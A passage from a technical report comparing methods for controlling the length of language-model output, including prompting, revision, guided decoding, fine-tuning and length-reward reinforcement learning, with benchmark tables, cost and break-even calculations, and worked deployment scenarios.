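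Wu and colleagues, who developed ART, found that it cut the model's output from about 6,900 tokens to about 5,100 while accuracy stayed at 60.8%. The two studies nearly agree on the original model but differ by almost 10 points on ART. Differences in the prompts, the sampling settings or the saved version of the model could be responsible. With the developers' figures, ART's output would be both shorter and more accurate than the guided model's, so the ranking would reverse.

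Average accuracy can also fail to show that a model solves fewer problems after training. In Wu and colleagues' test, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 83.3% to 76.7%, a difference of two problems. The trained model apparently solved fewer problems but solved some of them more reliably.

Training on maths had little effect on accuracy elsewhere. On a private benchmark covering ten other domains, the model's answers became 34% shorter and average accuracy fell from 25.2% to 24.9%. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, wrote 13% less, and its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 30.0%. These side effects are much smaller than those Llama-3.1-8B showed in the *LARFT* experiments, perhaps because Wu and colleagues rewarded correct answers as well as length.

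### Prompting, decoding and training together

Two studies test all three approaches on the same models, again to shorten reasoning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two DeepSeek reasoning models and five sets of maths problems. The table shows some of the results. Chain of Draft is a prompt that asks for very brief steps, and DEER stops the reasoning when the model seems confident of its answer.

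| Method | Type | 1.5B tokens | 1.5B correct (%) | 7B tokens | 7B correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10,178 | 59.0 | 8,199 | 73.3 |
| Chain of Draft | Prompt | 9,527 | 58.3 | 7,178 | 72.6 |
| DEER | Decoding | 7,480 | 57.1 | 6,248 | 72.4 |
| Concise self-training | Supervised | 7,892 | 55.6 | 8,089 | 71.6 |
| LASER | Reinforcement learning | 4,909 | 59.8 | 3,660 | 72.8 |
| L1 | Reinforcement learning | 2,268 | 57.8 | 2,356 | 67.3 |
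| On-policy fine-tuning | Supervised, own fresh answers | 2,186 | 59.9 | 2,454 | 72.8 |

Reinforcement learning shortened the reasoning far more than prompting or decoding control. Zhao and colleagues rank methods by accuracy divided by tokens, which can favour a less accurate method that uses fewer tokens. By that measure, L1 ranks above LASER on the larger model, although its accuracy is 5.5 percentage points lower.

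Zhao and colleagues' own method suggests that reinforcement learning may not be essential. It samples eight solutions per problem, trains the model on the correct ones under 3,500 tokens with an ordinary supervised loss, and then samples again from the updated model. When they generated a larger batch of solutions and refreshed it only every 50 training steps, the 7B model's answers became only modestly shorter and much less accurate. Training on fresh answers from the model itself seems to matter a great deal. This could help explain why supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers did so badly in *LARFT*, but neither study tested training on fresh answers with requested lengths.

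Some of the shortening may come from the training window, the maximum length allowed during training. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) notes that most length-control methods train with a much shorter window than the original model had, often about 4,000 tokens instead of 16,000 to 24,000. A short window can shorten answers even without a length reward, as happened with GRPO in the LACONIC experiments. Zhao and colleagues' comparison includes no model trained with a short window and no length reward, so it can't separate the two effects.

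The token limit during testing can also change the ranking. When Wu and colleagues trained one small model with each of several rewards, Kimi's length penalty did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens, but accuracy stalled or collapsed with a limit of 32,000.

The other broad comparison, *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested seven methods on six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that none was best everywhere. Three of these methods also appear in Zhao and colleagues' study, so the results can be compared on the same GSM8K problems with models of the same size. The main difference is that DeepSeek-7B is a reasoning model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model. O1-Pruner uses a length-based reward, and TokenSkip trains a model on solutions with the less important tokens removed.

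| Method | DeepSeek-7B tokens | DeepSeek-7B correct (%) | Qwen2.5-7B tokens | Qwen2.5-7B correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,701 | 92.5 | 293 | 90.6 |
| Chain of Draft | 605 | 91.4 | 46 | 64.8 |
| O1-Pruner | 1,439 | 92.0 | 206 | 79.2 |
| TokenSkip | 4,323 | 86.1 | 215 | 88.6 |

Chain of Draft works well on the reasoning model and poorly on the chat model, while TokenSkip does the opposite. The reasoning model could drop two thirds of its text with little loss because much of it was unnecessary. The chat model's solutions were already short, so the Chain of Draft prompt removed steps that it needed. Model size also mattered. With Chain of Draft, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used 56 tokens instead of 277 and lost 8 points, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost 26. Huang and colleagues ran each method under one protocol, but their results still give no single ranking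 that a developer could apply to a new model without testing it.

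## Adding up the cost and choosing a method

A more accurate method is only worth using if it costs less than the misses it prevents. The cost of any method has three parts:

total cost = one-off cost + (requests × cost per request) + (model changes × cost of each change)

The one-off cost covers data, training and evaluation. The cost per request covers extra tokens and extra calls, which also make users wait longer. Upkeep covers retesting or retraining when the base model changes. Prompts and repeated calls cost almost nothing to set up but make every request more expensive, while training costs a lot to set up but doesn't add to the cost of each request.

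The dollar estimates below depend on assumed token counts and working hours, which developers should replace with their own.

### One-off costs

*LARFT* reports training on eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs) but gives no running time. Its other settings allow a rough estimate. The model wrote four outputs for each of 8,732 examples and went through the examples three times, which makes about 105,000 outputs. Based on the midpoints of the paper's length ranges, the average target was about 655 words, or 850 tokens. At that length, the model would have written about 89 million tokens during training.

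Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists what the company charges to train open models on its hardware. For Qwen3-8B, a million tokens cost $0.195 to read, $0.60 to write and $0.44 to train on. At those rates, a run of this size would cost about $190, or about $1,600 if every output reached the 8,000-token cap. The service uses LoRA instead of training the whole model, so the results might differ from LARFT's.

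A developer could also rent the GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the price of an H100, a newer GPU than the A100, at $2.82 an hour. Renting eight costs about $541 a day.

*LARFT* estimates that its counting exercise adds about 20% to the cost of ordinary GRPO, assuming one extra pass per prompt. But the paper's algorithm makes a counting example from each of the four outputs. In the $190 estimate, the exercise adds about 30%.

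Preparing the data is cheap too. After simple filters removed unsuitable tasks, about 98,700 examples remained for GPT-4.1 to judge. According to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At 1,500 input tokens and 250 output tokens per example, judging all the examples with GPT-6 Luna would cost less than $30.

A length guide needs far more data. Zhang and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers to each of about 2 million prompts. At 500 tokens per answer, generating them all with Qwen3-8B would cost almost $10,000. A guide for a single task might need much less data, but their guides kept improving with more prompts and more answers per prompt.

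Labour is usually the largest one-off cost. At $100 an hour, 100 hours of preparing data, fixing failed runs and checking results costs $10,000, about 50 times the estimated price of the training run.

### The cost of each request

The next table shows the estimated cost of writing a million 200-word answers using GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off. The estimates assume 200 tokens for the request, 260 for the answer, 400 for the countdown instructions and three for each countdown marker. Each revision call resends the request and the latest answer, plus 40 tokens of feedback.

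| Method | Input tokens per answer | Output tokens per answer | Cost per million answers | Time compared with a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 200 | 260 | $150 | 1× |
| One revision | 700 | 520 | $330 | 2× |
| Countdown prompt | 600 | 860 | $490 | 3.3× |
| Best of eight | 1,600 | 2,080 | $1,200 | About 1× if the calls run in parallel |
| Seven revisions | 3,700 | 2,080 | $1,410 | 8× |

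Revision with memory resends the whole conversation each round. Seven rounds would need about 10,000 input tokens per answer and cost $2,040 per million answers, unless the provider discounts repeated input.

The figures for eight calls are upper limits, because a program can stop as soon as an answer fits. If each call succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of calls out of a maximum of k is:

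[1 − (1 − p)^k] / p

With a limit of eight calls, a model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 5.7 calls on average. At 50% it needs 2.0, and at 90% it needs 1.1. A better prompt therefore also lowers the cost of retrying.

The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of method. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Sol always generates hidden reasoning tokens before it answers. With 500 of these tokens per answer, a million plain answers would cost $8,000, more than five times as much as seven revisions on Luna.

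Guided decoding slows generation but needs no extra calls. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, running the guide at every step made decoding 4.55 times slower. They reduced this to 1.9 times by skipping the guide whenever the generator gave a few tokens most of the probability, so the guide ran at 19.5% of steps. They don't report how skipping affects length accuracy, and the slowdown depends on the hardware and its load.

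This slowdown makes the guide a poor way to save time or GPU costs. If each token takes 1.9 times as long, the guide has to remove more than 47% of the tokens to finish an answer sooner. Steering shortened Zhang and colleagues' MATH500 solutions by about 38%, so at that speed they would still take about 17% longer to generate.

### Upkeep when the model changes

When the model changes, a prompt needs only a new baseline test and a recalculation of any corrected length target. A trained model needs another training run, and a length guide needs new sample answers as well.

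These changes can come at short notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' warning before it retires a generally available model, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1. Training services for open models also drop old ones. Thinking Machines retired 19 models on 12 June 2026, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the four that *LARFT* used. Customers who had downloaded their trained weights could keep using them but would have to go elsewhere to train that model again.

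### When training pays for itself

Training pays for itself once the savings on individual requests add up to the one-off cost:

break-even volume = one-off cost / saving per request

Suppose an open model summarises 1,000-token articles in 100 words, or about 130 tokens. Each revision resends the article and the latest summary, and adds 70 tokens of feedback. At Thinking Machines' rates for Qwen3-8B, used here as a stand-in for running costs, a million first drafts cost $273 and a million revisions cost $312.

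If training reduces the average number of revisions per summary from 1.5 to 0.2, it saves $406 per million summaries. With $10,000 of labour and a $190 training run, training breaks even at about 25 million summaries. Without the labour cost, it would break even at under half a million.

A discount on repeated input would raise the break-even volume. Thinking Machines charges $0.039 per million tokens for input it has already processed. If that rate applied to the article in every revision, a million revisions would cost $156 and the break-even volume would double to about 50 million.

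Training sometimes saves no money. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI. At those rates, a million 200-word answers cost $992. GPT-6 Luna could draft each answer and revise it four times for a total of $870, with no training cost.

### How a newer model can cancel the saving

Suppose a new base model is released at the same price and needs only 0.3 revisions per summary without training. A trained model that needs 0.2 then saves only 0.1 revisions per summary, or $31 per million summaries. The break-even volume rises from 25 million to about 330 million summaries, so a new training project is no longer worth starting. A developer who has already paid for training gains little by keeping the old model and misses any other improvements in the new one.

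Models can differ this much. In Xie and Lee's test on MT-Bench-LI, o4-mini hit the exact length 46.9% of the time with a plain instruction, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4.1. Part of o4-mini's advantage probably comes from hidden reasoning, which the user also pays for.

Falling prices have a similar effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna. A cut of that size reduces the saving from each avoided call to a fifth, so the break-even volume rises fivefold.

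GPU rents have sometimes risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Higher rents make every revision more expensive for someone who rents GPUs to run an open model, so training pays off sooner, as long as labour makes up most of its cost.

### Product texts under a strict character limit

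Suppose a shop wants a closed model to write product descriptions of at most 300 characters. The first method to try is a prompt that asks for about 40 words, followed by a program that counts characters. At Retkowski and Waibel's average of 6.31 characters per word, 40 words are about 252 characters, which leaves some room for error. If a description is too long, the program sends it back to the model for revision with the number of excess characters, up to three times.

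The program has to count the same way the shop's database does. Some systems count bytes, so an accented letter may count as two, and a web page may store "&" as five characters.

If the third revision is still too long, the program deletes whole sentences from the end. If even the first sentence doesn't fit, it uses a fixed template with the product's name and size. These two steps keep every text within the limit, whatever the model writes.

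The shop should test the system on about 300 different products, recording how often it needs the fallback and whether each text includes the required facts. If none of the 300 needs the fallback, the true rate is probably below 1%. A rising fallback rate is a sign of failure, and so are texts that fit only because they leave out something important, such as a safety warning.

With 300 tokens of product data per request, GPT-6 Luna would cost at most about $254 per million products, even if every text needed three revisions. A catalogue of 100,000 products would therefore cost about $25. Training that removed every revision would save at most $198 per million products, so a $10,000 training project would need about 50 million products to break even. The shop should stay with prompting and revision.

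### Millions of 100-word summaries

A news service runs its own open model and needs 5 million summaries a month for a year, each between 90 and 110 words long. It should start by putting a corrected word target in the prompt and revising summaries that miss the range up to twice. This may be good enough, and it shows how much training could save.

A one-off cost of $10,190 spread over 60 million summaries comes to about $170 per million. A million revisions cost $312, so training pays off only if it removes at least 0.55 revisions per summary. If a test on 500 articles shows that the prompted model needs fewer revisions than that, the service should keep the prompt.

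If the model needs many more, the fallback is reinforcement learning with a length reward. Under the earlier assumptions, removing 1.3 revisions per summary would save about $24,300 over the year, or about $14,100 after the one-off cost. The trained model is acceptable only if, in a test on new articles, it needs at least 0.55 fewer revisions per summary than the original and makes no more factual errors. Length training sometimes damages unrelated abilities, so anyone using the same model for other tasks should retest it on those too.

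Guided decoding is less attractive here. If running costs rise in proportion to the 1.9-fold slowdown, the guide adds about $246 per million summaries. It would have to remove 0.79 revisions per summary to cover that, before counting the cost of training it. It also targets a token count, so some summaries would still miss the word range.

Padding, repeated facts and sudden endings are signs that the model has learned to meet the length target by writing worse text. The project has also failed if a newer model does equally well with a plain prompt before the service recovers its costs. The service should therefore test new models before it starts training and again every few months.

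### A reasoning model that costs too much

Suppose a company sends 100,000 problems a month to GPT-6 Astra, which uses 8,000 output tokens on each, nearly all of them hidden reasoning. At $50 per million output tokens, this costs $40,000 a month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort settings from "low" to "max", so the company should first try lowering the effort one level at a time.

The bill can also fall without shorter reasoning. If the work can wait, OpenAI's half-price batch jobs would bring the cost of the same tokens down to $20,000. Moving to GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million output tokens, would save 20% if it used the same number of tokens.

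A lower setting has to keep accuracy within an agreed margin, especially on the hardest problems. Checking this takes a large test. With 1,000 problems and 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point drop could easily be chance. Running both settings on the same problems usually gives a more precise comparison.

If the company retries failed problems, it should also compare the cost per solved problem, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. At 8,000 tokens per attempt and 80% success, each solved problem takes 10,000 tokens on average. At 5,000 tokens per attempt and 45% success, it takes about 11,100, so the shorter reasoning costs more.

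If lower effort fails the test, the company can send easier problems to a cheaper model, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, whose output tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's. Signs of failure include more retries, more errors on hard problems, and visible answers that get longer as the hidden reasoning gets shorter.

With an open model, the fallback is training with a length penalty, but the cost is harder to recover because tokens are cheap. Suppose the model writes 16 answers of 3,000 tokens to each of 40,000 training problems. At Thinking Machines' rates for Qwen3.5-9B, writing those answers and training on them costs about $4,400, and the same labour as before brings the total to $14,400. If training cuts each 8,000-token answer by 40%, it saves about $0.0026 per request. Training would then pay for itself after about 5.6 million requests, or more than four years at 100,000 a month.

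### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods. Only a program that enforces the limit can guarantee it, and any of the other methods can run before that program.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Latency | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or corrected prompt | None | Almost nothing | No change | Yes |
| Countdown prompt | None | About three times the tokens | About 3× | Yes, if the model follows the markers |
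| Best of N | None | Up to N calls | Little change if calls run in parallel | Yes |
| Revision with a counter | None, but the program detects every miss | One call per round | Rises with each round | Yes |
| Counting and trimming | Upper limit | Almost nothing, but may lose content | No change | Yes |
| Output cap | Upper limit in tokens | Nothing extra, but may cut a sentence | No increase | Yes, but the cap includes hidden reasoning |
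| Length guide | None | Training data, a second model and more GPU time | 1.9× to 4.55× per token | No |
| Fine-tuning on labels or preference pairs | None | Data, training and labour | Little change | Only with hosted fine-tuning |
| Countdown in the position encoding | None, but usually within a few tokens | Training and custom code | Little change | No |
| Reinforcement learning with a length reward | None | Training and labour | Little change | Only with a hosted service that accepts a scoring program |
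| Length penalty for reasoning | None for any single answer | Training and labour | Falls as answers get shorter | Rarely, so use effort settings |
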